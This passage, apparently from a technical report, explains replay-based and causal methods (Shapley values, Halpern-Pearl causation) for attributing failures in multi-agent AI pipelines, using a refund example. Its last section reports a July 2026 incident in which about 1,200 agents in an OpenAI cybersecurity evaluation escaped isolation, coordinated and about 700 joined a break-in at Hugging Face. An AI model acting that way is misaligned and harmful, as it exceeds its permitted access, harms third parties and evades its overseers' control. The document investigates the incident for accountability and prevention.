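To test the refund agent, for instance, SymTrace would supply the old rule and the undated summary from the record, and the agent would decide again what to pay. If the developers had since reworded the orchestrator's prompt, the first request would no longer match the record, and the replay would stop so that the investigator didn't unknowingly test a different run.

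Luan and colleagues first checked whether replaying a run without a repair reproduces the original failure. They restored each run to the step that human annotators had marked as faulty and let the agent act again. A language model then judged whether the same failure had occurred.

| | Complete rerun | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, share of all attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

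All 6,159 events reused in the replays matched the record. Variation arose mostly at the marked step and after it. In one case, three replays with identical histories produced three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but refused the replayed one because it had received too many requests. The judge also made some mistakes. A manual check confirmed five, and in all of them the judge had missed a genuine reproduction.

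In the 71% of failures where SymTrace reused only two or three events, replay beat a complete rerun by about 10 percentage points. The advantage was about 26 points when it reused nine or more events. Replay should therefore help most with long runs, where a rerun can diverge at many points.

### Repairing a run at one step

The researchers then tried to repair each failure with a single intervention. They used fixed rules to search every step for four symptoms: a violated constraint, repetition without progress, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between plan and action. A language model confirmed or rejected each finding without seeing the correct answer. SymTrace restored the run at the first step whose suspicion score passed a threshold, described the symptom and the evidence to the agent, and asked it to reconsider.

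| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Last step, general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
| Random step, general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Complete rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Complete rerun with reflection | 3 | 4.29% |
| Complete rerun | 3 | 6.90% |
| Suspicious step, advice about the symptom | 1 | 20.15% |

The targeted method repaired nearly three times as many failures as the best whole-task method, with fewer attempts. The poor result for random steps shows that restoring a run and asking an agent to check its work isn't enough. But the targeted method differed from the random one in both the step it chose and the advice it gave, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two. They also did not replay the suspicious step without advice, which would have shown how often the agent recovers there by itself.

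Their call counts also cast doubt on the comparison. If every unrepaired failure used its three complete reruns, there were at least 1,534 reruns, yet the researchers recorded only 1,021 model calls for them. Either the recording missed calls or some reruns ended before the agents did anything. If some reruns did end that early, 6.90% would understate what a working rerun can achieve.

A repair rate of 20% leaves four out of five failures unexplained. Some of the suspected steps in those runs may have been harmless, and others may have been faulty but impossible to repair with one piece of advice.

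### Redrawing one decision at a time

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a test that reruns an agent's decision under the same conditions and measures how often the outcome changes. Unlike a repair test, it doesn't need anyone to propose a correction.

Shah treats a run as a structural causal model, in which each variable follows from earlier ones by a fixed mechanism, possibly with an element of chance:

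τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

Here aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the result the tool returns, and y is the outcome's score, between 0 and 1. The agent draws its action from a probability distribution, aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ), where sₖ is all the information available to it at step k and π is the language model. Shah writes about a single agent, but the description also fits a pipeline if each step uses the instructions and context of the agent that acts.

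An *intervention* sets or changes one of these variables and lets everything after it run again. There are five kinds.

| Intervention | What the investigator does | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Lets the agent decide again from the same state | The policy agent chooses a rule again |
| Action | Dictates the action | The policy agent returns the current rule |
| Observation | Replaces a tool's result | The search returns only the current rule |
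| Context | Edits the history that the agent sees | The summary includes the rule's date |
| Policy | Switches to another model from this step on | A newer model takes over at step 3 |

A single continuation is weak evidence, so the investigator runs many and reports the failure rate with a confidence interval. Suppose the shop runs 100 continuations in a test system for each redrawn decision.

| Decision redrawn | Failures out of 100 | Change from the original failure |
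|---|---|---|
| Step 2: which rule to return | 55 | −45 points |
| Step 3: what to put in the summary | 80 | −20 points |
| Step 4: what to pay | 100 | 0 |

When the orchestrator writes its summary again, it sometimes includes the date, and the refund agent then asks about the rule. With the undated summary, the refund agent pays 100 euros every time.

Shah warns against blaming step 2 just because redrawing it prevents the most failures. Redrawing a step also redraws every later one, so an early step can appear to have a large effect even if it contains no mistake. If the shop redrew step 1, where the orchestrator made no mistake, the policy agent would also get a new chance, and the failure rate might again be about 55%.

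Shah defines the "point of commitment" as the latest step at which redrawing the decision still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In the refund run, this is step 3. Redrawing it gives a failure rate with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%, well below 100%, while every run still fails after redrawing step 4.

The same figures can also be used to estimate how much each step raised the chance of failure. That chance was 55% before step 2, 80% after the policy agent returned the old rule, and 100% after the orchestrator dropped the date. The old rule therefore added 25 points and the missing date 20. If step 2 had made no difference, redrawing it would have given about 80 failures, the same as redrawing step 3. It's better to report the whole series, because reporting only the point of commitment leaves out the step that did slightly more damage.

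The rule's result also depends on the number of continuations. Suppose the refund agent questions an undated rate in 2% of cases. A test with 100 continuations would probably miss this, and the result would be step 3. With 1,000, the effect would become detectable and the result would move to step 4, although the pipeline had not changed. The investigator can avoid this by deciding beforehand how large an effect has to be to matter.

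Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known causes. In a three-step model whose middle step decided the outcome, the rule identified that step. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, Shah uses a different calculation, Shapley values, to divide the responsibility between them.

Runs of real agents may not have such a clear turning point. *Before the Fall* replayed 25 natural failures of small local models on tasks that include refunds and orders. Replay located a turning point within the run in 13 cases. Five runs were failing from the start, and seven were too unstable for replay to locate one. When the researchers planted subtle faults in 50 other runs, replay located a turning point in only seven. They conclude that such methods should report their uncertainty, which in practice means allowing "no clear step" as a result.

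### Subtracting the recoveries that happen anyway

A correction deserves credit only for the successes it adds. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built this into a benchmark that tests how well language models diagnose failed runs. The model under test names a step t and one replacement action a′. The benchmark restores the run to that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It then does the same with the agent's original action aₜ, as a placebo:

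score(t, a′) = success rate after a′ − success rate after aₜ

Suppose a model generates a fix in which the policy agent returns the current rule at step 2, and 95% of the continuations then pay the right amount. In the placebo, the policy agent returns the old rule again, and the orchestrator and later agents run again from there. This is the same as redrawing step 3, so 80% fail and 20% succeed. The score is the difference in success rates, 95 − 20 = 75 percentage points.

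A model could score even higher by correcting step 4. If replacing that step with "pay 40 euros" always works, the success rate is 100%. The placebo repeats the payment of 100 euros and never succeeds, so the score is 100 points. The score measures how well one change makes the run succeed, and a late change can do that without correcting the original mistake. Canale and Soulis say that an effective intervention is not the same as a root cause. An investigator who wants to find the origin should compare the scores of several steps rather than just take the highest.

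The benchmark's tasks resemble the refund example. A simulated online retailer has customers, orders, documents and stock, and an agent must handle late deliveries, product recalls or damaged goods. In the late-delivery tasks, the agent has to find the current compensation policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and apply an annual limit. A program checks the shop's final state, down to the cent. Since only one agent works on each task, the benchmark does not test handoffs.

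Canale and Soulis kept only recurring failures, requiring the agent to fail at least two of three fresh attempts. They then replayed the agent's own action at the first irreversible step five times and dropped the run if more than one continuation succeeded. This left 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. Each score used five continuations for the correction and five for the placebo. They removed or shortened free text in replacement actions to prevent a model from using it to give the agent advice.

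One run shows why the placebo is needed. The agent had issued the correct refunds but sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43.

| Proposed correction | Models | Success with correction | Success with original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a better email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
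| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

In the last row, repeating step 42 unchanged gave the agent another chance to write the email, and three of five continuations succeeded without any correction. If the model had proposed a harmless change at that step, someone testing without a placebo might have credited the change with a 60% repair rate. Instead, the model proposed a wrong refund, which made every continuation fail.

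### How well 13 models diagnosed the failures

Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 scored highest at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest at +32.3. Canale and Soulis compared all 78 pairs of models and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. The benchmark shows that current models can often propose a correction that works, but it doesn't establish which model does this best.

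Small changes in the set-up could also change the ranking. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting because they would otherwise have used up the output limit. With a higher limit and the top setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points, enough to move it from last to fourth. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored zero on seven runs because its reasoning left no room for an answer. Its average on the runs it did answer would have put it first.

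Replaying a randomly chosen step without changing anything led to success 27.7% of the time, even though the researchers had selected persistent failures. A random step often comes before the mistake, so replaying it probably gave the agent another chance to avoid the mistake. Subtracting the placebo reduced this baseline to −0.6 points, close to the expected zero.

The benchmark also makes it harder to score well by always naming the last step, a shortcut that worked very well on some labelled collections. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. When models chose to correct the last step themselves, they succeeded 90% of the time, because most of those runs were missing just one action at the end.

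Agreeing with other models about which step is at fault is a different skill from repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra picked the most common choice on 87% of the runs, more than any other model, but ranked eighth in repair. This supports scoring a diagnosis by whether acting on it fixes the run, at least if the purpose is repair. For five of the 62 failures, no model's correction worked, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

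Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened. The supervisor could replace one irreversible action per run with another action before it was taken, without knowing whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points when working afterwards and +30.6 when supervising live. Live, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. A shop that wants a model to approve refunds should therefore test it on live decisions, since a model that explains past failures well may not do as well live.

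The results come from one simulated shop, and one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. The selection also excluded failures that occur only occasionally. When the researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three that recurred, and none passed the replay check. As agents improve, more of their failures may be occasional. For these, a redraw with many continuations is more informative than five tries at a correction.

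### DoVer and REFLECT

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to pipelines with an orchestrator. It splits a failed run into "trials", each starting when the orchestrator makes a new plan. For each trial, a language model proposes what went wrong and edits the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions. The pipeline then resumes from a saved state, three times per edit.

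On tasks for Magentic-One, 18% to 28% of the resumed runs succeeded, and on maths problems for an AG2 team 49% did. DoVer also sorts the proposed explanations by what the replays showed:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of three runs succeed |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but at least two follow the edit and make clear progress |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and at least two follow the edit without clear progress |
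| Inconclusive | Anything else, typically because the agents did not carry out the edit |

The inconclusive verdict is useful because a repair can fail even when the diagnosis is correct. Depending on the set of tasks, 29% to 67% of the explanations tested on Magentic-One were judged inconclusive. In one run, the orchestrator told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could repair three tasks that had been inconclusive.

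Ma and colleagues did not report how often runs succeed when they resume without an edit, so some "validated" explanations may come from runs that would have succeeded on a second try anyway. A refuted explanation may also be partly right, since a run with two faults can still fail after an edit fixes one of them.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the replay to improve the diagnosis itself. The method proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a patch for that particular mistake, and compares the failed and repaired versions before making its final choice. On four benchmarks, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to read the log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that REFLECT's tests also included placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, which help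 rule out the possibility that any interruption would have fixed the run.

### When a restored run is not the original run

All these methods assume that the restored run is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that this assumption can easily fail. They used an environment whose tools fail at random and replaced the language model with a fixed script, so that any difference had to come from the environment. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored it and compared what followed with the original run.

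The restored snapshots were byte-for-byte identical to the saved ones, but the continuations differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed these differences.

The snapshot did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so each copy restarted the sequence from the beginning. The copies got the same numbers as each other, but not the numbers that came next in the original run. Once the researchers saved and restored the position too, every continuation matched the original.

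Rebuilding the state by rerunning all the recorded steps also worked, because the program drew the same random numbers along the way. A replay that returns stored tool results without running the tools, as SymTrace's does, might skip those draws and would then need to restore the random number generator's position separately.

The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might change its plan after an unexpected tool failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this. Their result shows that a matching snapshot is not enough evidence of a faithful replay. They did not measure how often published conclusions are wrong because researchers relied on matching snapshots.

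In AppWorld, the collection of mock apps, they found that restoring the database files had no effect and produced no error message, because the program kept using a copy in memory. In the refund pipeline, a similar fault could leave the 100-euro payment from one continuation in the test account when the next one begins. The checker might then confirm a refund that the new continuation never made.

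A replay can also be misleading if the investigator corrects the record of a step but not the environment that the step changed. Suppose the investigator edits the record at step 4 to show a payment of 40 euros, but the test account still shows 100. The checker's response to that contradiction reveals little about what would have happened if the refund agent had paid 40. To test the correction, the investigator has to restore the account to its state before the payment and then make the 40-euro payment.

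Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers measure and report how often an unedited restored run agrees with a separate reference run. They found no such figure for DoVer, REFLECT or Causal Agent Replay. Luan and colleagues verified that the replayed agents received the recorded results, but that check does not cover the state of outside systems. ReplayRCA has a stronger check. It repeats every earlier action and requires each tool result to match exactly, which is much easier in a simulated shop than in a real one.

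### Side effects

Running the 300 continuations in the refund example on the live account would pay out 26,100 euros if every run that avoids the mistake pays 40 euros. The shop therefore needs a test copy with a simulated payment tool. Shah excludes real tools with side effects for the same reason.

According to Luan and colleagues, a replay can safely begin after an earlier write to an outside system only if the later steps don't depend on that write, the investigator can reset the system and safely repeat the write, or the service can restore its earlier state. Replaying the refund run from step 2 or step 4 is relatively simple because no money has moved yet. Replaying the checker at step 5 requires a test account that already contains the 100-euro payment.

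The simulated tool should behave like the real one in every way that affects the agents. If the real payment service requires confirmation above a certain amount and the simulation doesn't, the refund agent may fail in the test even though it would have stopped in practice.

### Models that vary at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero is meant to make a model choose the most likely next word every time, but a hosted model can still give different answers to the same request. Shah attributes this to providers processing several requests together in a batch. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

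Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of four comparable answers matched. That sample is tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Shah likewise found that a local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time.

A shop that uses a hosted model can still compare failure rates if it runs enough continuations with and without the change. It should run both sets at about the same time, because the provider may update the model in between. If the original version is no longer available, resampling step 2 shows how the new version chooses between the rules. This is useful for preventing another mistake but is weaker evidence about the original mistake.

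### Cost

Canale and Soulis made 66,074 model calls for their whole study, including development, and processed about 960 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Investigating one failure can take far less computation, but the amount rises steeply with the length of the run. Redrawing every step of an n-step run K times takes up to K × n(n + 1)/2 live steps, because each continuation has to run to the end. With 100 continuations per step, the maximum is 1,500 live steps for the refund run and more than 1.2 million for a run of 156 steps, the average length in LongRCA Bench.

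For long runs, it makes sense to have a trace reader suggest a few steps and to replay only those. Luan and colleagues' targeted repairs took 10 to 15 recorded calls per repaired failure, depending on the system, compared with 23 to 36 for complete reruns. The second range is uncertain because their call counts have gaps.

Running too few continuations to save money can hide a cause. In the refund run, redrawing step 3 rescues one run in five. With five continuations, there is a one-in-three chance that all of them fail, making step 3 look as irrelevant as step 4. With 20, the chance is about 1%. The shop could start with 20 continuations for each suspected step and run more only where the result would change what it repairs.

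## Failures with several joint causes

Most replay tests change one step at a time, which can mislead an investigator when a run contains more than one mistake. About a third of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined had a second, independent fault. Qi and colleagues want researchers to look for sets of responsible steps and shared contributions instead of single causes.

### Two errors in one run

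The refund run can be varied in two ways. In the first, the shop has moved its checker ahead of the payment. The policy agent returns last year's rule, and the checker approves the 100-euro refund without comparing it with the current rule. The current rule would have led to a 40-euro refund, and a proper check would have stopped the 100-euro one, so the overpayment requires both errors.

In the second variation, nothing checks the payment, and an additional order agent looks up the price. The policy agent again returns last year's rule, and the order agent reports the price before a discount, 250 euros instead of 200. The customer gets 125 euros. Correcting only the rule would reduce the payment to 50 euros, and correcting only the price would reduce it to 100. Both amounts are more than the correct 40 euros, so either error alone is enough to cause an overpayment.

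Suppose that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the investigator redraws it (lets the agent decide again from the same situation), and that the two are independent. The chance of an overpayment then depends on which steps the investigator keeps as they were in the recorded run:

| Steps kept as recorded | Failure needs both errors | Either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 |
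| One of the two | 0.3 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The single-step effect is how much the chance of failure falls when the investigator redraws one step and keeps the other. If the failure needs both errors, this effect is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for each step. The two effects add up to 1.4, although redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91. If either error alone is enough to cause the failure, both effects are 0 because the error in the other step remains. In that case, an investigator who tries one repair at a time would reject two correct diagnoses.

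The methods from earlier sections do not solve this. The two errors contribute equally in each variation. Under Who&When's definition, both are decisive in the first variation, and the policy agent gets the label only because it acted first. Shah's point of commitment, the last step at which redrawing still helps, is the checker's step in the first variation and the step of whichever agent acted first in the second.

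### Dividing the failure with the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the steps, and they divide the increase in the chance of failure. The investigator starts with every step redrawn, then fixes the steps one after another at what they did in the recorded run, and notes how much each one adds. The amounts depend on the order, so each step's share is its average over all possible orders. For step i in a run with a set N of n steps, the share is

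φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of steps that does not contain i. The value v(S) is the chance of failure when the steps in S stay as recorded and the agents resample the rest. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the steps in which exactly the steps in S come before i.

With two steps, there are two possible orders. If the failure needs both errors, the first step in the order raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, which adds 0.21, and the second raises it from 0.3 to 1, which adds 0.7. Each step comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455. The two shares add up to the total increase of 0.91.

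If either error alone is enough to cause the overpayment, whichever error is added first raises the chance of overpaying from 0.51 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each error's share is (0.49 + 0) / 2 = 0.245, and the total is 0.49. The total is smaller because this pipeline overpays in about half of its runs even without the two recorded errors, so they made less difference.

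Shah simulated the first case with the same probabilities and added a third step that does not affect the outcome. The estimated shares of the two faulty steps were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact 0.455. All the shares summed to 0.909, so the third step must have received about 0.02, which gives an idea of the sampling error. Shah did not test a failure that either error alone could cause.

### Shapley values in studies of agents

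Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate a Shapley value for each agent rather than for each step. They use it as one factor in a "bottleneck score":

score = Shapley value × (simulated outcome if this agent performs normally − actual outcome) × indicator

The indicator is tied to a threshold for success. The middle factor is a single-agent effect, so the score has the weakness that Shapley values are meant to avoid. If either of two errors is enough to cause the failure, correcting one agent leaves the outcome unchanged, and both agents score zero however large their Shapley values are. The paper acknowledges that its approach has limits with feedback loops and collaborative failures.

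On Who&When, the method found the faulty step in 36.2% of the short runs and 18.2% of the long ones, well above the three GPT-4o prompting methods it was compared with. On the short runs, it named the right agent in 48.5% of cases, compared with 54.3% when GPT-4o read the whole trace, although the paper describes the method as better on every measure. Removing the Shapley values lowered accuracy on the short runs by 6.4 points for the agent and 11.7 for the step. Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing. If these scores come from that tenth, they rest on about 13 short runs, and the 6.4-point drop amounts to less than one run.

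They also tested repairs on 50 failed runs. A language model rewrote the faulty instruction according to the diagnosis, and the agents continued from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. These results support the diagnoses as a whole but do little to show whether the Shapley values helped, because the researchers did not repeat the repairs without them.

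Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the Shapley value to single actions. They studied three simulations: an economy and a stock market with 10 agents each, and a social network with 20. For each of five language models, they collected five runs per simulation that ended in an extreme event, such as a burst of unstable inflation or strong polarisation. To calculate v(S), they replayed the actions in S and replaced all others with a safe action that experts had chosen. In the stock market, the safe action was to hold one's shares. The agents made no new decisions during the replay, so only the simulated environment could respond to a change.

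A minority of agents usually contributed most of the risk. In the economy, most of the risk typically built up long before the event, whereas in the social network it formed near the end. To check the shares, the researchers replaced the 3 or 10 highest-valued actions and measured how far the risk fell. The Shapley method achieved the largest fall in 24 of 30 comparisons, and AgenTracer in the other six. The check somewhat favours the Shapley method because it replaces actions the same way the method does when it calculates the shares.

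The shares do not reliably show which actions to replace. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, replacing the three "most dangerous" actions raised the risk by 32%. A Shapley value averages over many combinations of actions, so it does not predict what will happen in any particular combination.

### Which events count as causes

A Shapley value measures how much a step contributed. Deciding whether an event is a cause at all is a separate problem, which philosophers and computer scientists call *actual causation*. Lawyers often use the but-for test, which works like the counterfactual test of Why-Because Analysis. Under this test, both errors in the refund variations are causes when the failure needs both, but neither is a cause when either alone is enough. The second result is hard to accept because the overpayment must have had a cause.

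Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an account that handles such cases in *Causes and Explanations* (2001). It describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine how each variable depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. An event, or a group of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

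1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables (possibly empty) such that the outcome would not have happened if the event had been different and these variables had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

When the failure needs both errors, both versions count each one as a cause. The versions disagree when either error is enough. The original version lets the investigator set other variables to values they did not actually have, with a further condition to exclude spurious causes. If the order agent had reported the right price, the overpayment would have depended on the old rule, so the old rule is a cause. The wrong price is a cause by the same argument. The modified version allows only actual values, so the two errors together are the cause and each is only part of it.

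Halpern illustrates the difference with two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the pair together is a cause under the modified definition. If it takes 80, only the first company is a cause, though the law would probably still call the second a contributor.

Halpern's definition also handles a case that the Shapley value gets wrong. Suppose the orchestrator asks two policy agents for the rule and uses the first answer it receives. Both send last year's rule, so if the first had sent nothing, the second answer would have led to the same overpayment. Under Halpern's definition, the first answer is a cause and the second is not, because if the second answer stays unused, as it actually was, removing the first prevents the overpayment. But an investigator who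 calculates Shapley values with "no answer" as the alternative attributes half of the overpayment to each answer. Since v(S) depends only on outcomes, the calculation cannot reflect which answer the orchestrator used. The investigator needs the record of dependencies for that.

The verdicts depend on how the investigator describes the situation. In the second refund variation, neither error alone is a cause of the event "the customer received too much" under the modified definition. But each is a cause of "the customer received 125 euros", because that exact amount required both errors. Halpern regards this sensitivity as an advantage, since the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about. He also says he knows of no convincing argument that one definition is the right one.

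### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of degree to the original definition:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every supporter has degree 1, because any of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

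When the failure needs both errors, k is 0 and each error has degree 1. When either error alone is enough, the failure depends on one only after the other is removed, so k is 1 and each has degree 1/2.

| For each of the two errors | Failure needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step effect | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.455 | 0.245 |
| But-for test | A cause | Not a cause |
| Modified definition | A cause | Part of a cause |
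| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |

Degrees of responsibility add up to 2 in the first column and 1 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The measure seems to fit how people judge responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people played a game of counting triangles as a group. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's work was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how participants assigned responsibility.

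### Cost

A run with n steps has 2ⁿ sets of steps, and an exact Shapley calculation requires v(S) for all of them. The five-step refund run has 32 sets, so running 100 continuations for each would take 3,200 continuations. Runs in LongRCA Bench average 156 steps, and a run of that length has about 9 × 10⁴⁶ sets.

Researchers therefore sample some of the possible orders. Tang and colleagues used 1,000 orders per run, which required about 338,000 simulations for the average run in their simulated economy. They compared the estimates with exact values only for small cases with 20 actions, where the two agreed very well. Sampling takes far more computation in a pipeline whose agents make their decisions again, because each continuation needs new model calls. Shah also estimates v(S) again whenever a set recurs, since reusing old estimates would make the results look more certain than they are.

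A shop could reduce the work by calculating shares for only three or four suspected steps. If there are only two, it can skip the formula and correct each one alone, then both together. The three results will show whether the failure needs both errors or whether either is enough. Actual causation is also hard to compute in general, and Halpern proves that deciding whether even a single event is a cause is NP-complete. For a pipeline, though, the greater difficulty is finding the equations.

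### What the shares depend on

The shares of 0.455 and 0.245 come from comparing each recorded step with a fresh attempt by the same agent. Comparing it with a correct action instead, such as the safe actions in the simulations, gives each error a share of 0.5 in both variations, so the shares no longer distinguish the two kinds of failure.

The choice of baseline matters most when an agent often makes the same error. Suppose the overpayment needs both errors, the policy agent picks the old rule in 10% of fresh attempts, and the checker approves wrong amounts in 90%. The policy agent's share is then 0.855 and the checker's only 0.055, because a fresh attempt by the checker usually repeats the error. Fresh attempts are a good baseline for finding out what was unusual about this run. The correct action is the better baseline for finding out what a sound checker would have prevented, and it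 gives each agent a share of half.

The shares also depend on how the investigator scores the outcome. In the second variation, the shop lost 85 euros. With correct actions as the baseline, the old rule accounts for 67.50 euros of that loss and the wrong price for 17.50. The two would have equal shares if the investigator scored only whether the shop overpaid.

The calculation can also assign too large a share to later steps that mostly pass on an earlier error. In the original refund run, the orchestrator's summary contains the rate of 50%. If the investigator keeps that summary as recorded and redraws the policy agent, the refund agent still reads 50%, even when the policy agent now finds the current rule. Keeping the recorded payment also makes the overpayment certain. With the failure rates from the replay example (55% with step 2 redrawn, 80% with step 3 redrawn and 100% with step 4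 redrawn), the summary and the payment each get about 18 points and the policy agent only 8. It would be better to keep only the suspected feature, such as the missing date, and let the orchestrator write the rest of the summary again.

### Blame and repair

A causal share does not measure blame, which Chockler and Halpern define as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and one has a live bullet without knowing it. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10 if he considers all ten equally likely to have the bullet. Courts may instead ask what someone should have known. What the policy agent should have known would depend on whether the search results showed the dates of the rules. The definitions deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives,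 both of which matter for moral judgment. The law does not always divide responsibility, and under American rules on joint liability the victim can sometimes recover the whole loss from one of two wrongdoers.

The shares also don't show which repair to choose. Suppose each error occurs independently in 30% of runs. If the overpayment needs both errors, the shop overpays in 9% of runs, and repairing either step brings this to zero, so the shop can pick the cheaper repair. If either error is enough, the shop overpays in 51% of runs. The first repair lowers this to 30% and the second to zero, so a shop that judges the first repair by itself may underestimate what the two achieve together.

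Repairing the flawed checker would prevent these overpayments just as well as repairing the policy agent, even though the checker's share was only 0.055. It would also catch amounts that are wrong for other reasons. A payment tool that looks up the rate itself, as in the CAST example, might be better still. The calculation would never include that tool, because it assigns shares only to steps that took place, and this safeguard was missing.

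## The investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident involved about 1,200 agents in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), one of three published investigations. OpenAI and Hugging Face published the other two. The three accounts differ partly because each team had different records and asked different questions.

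### What each team could see

Hugging Face wrote its first account of the incident, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. According to the disclosure, published on 16 July, the company used language models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, on its own computers. With it, the company reconstructed the timeline and listed the affected credentials, but could not tell which model had driven the attack. The disclosure gives no error rate for GLM-5.2's analysis.

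Identifying the agents required records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI wrote that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation also found OpenAI's host name.

OpenAI investigated how the break-in happened, why the safeguards failed and how to prevent another break-in. It could examine more than anyone else, including its network records, its staff's decisions and the training of the models. It reviewed millions of recorded runs, and outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings.

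On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was also working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, at an estimated cost of $400,000. They agreed to answer seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the evaluation contributed.

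| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its own log of more than 17,000 events | Network records, evaluation runs, training runs, staff | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files, conversations with nine researchers |
| Main question | What did the intruder reach? | Why did this happen, and what will prevent it? | What did the agents do, and why? |
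| Main gap | The agents' instructions and reasoning | An outside check on its account of training and management | Training, management and later events |

### Selecting and reading the transcripts

The agreed period open to the outside team began on 26 June, though virtually all the transcripts the team read date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) instead gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

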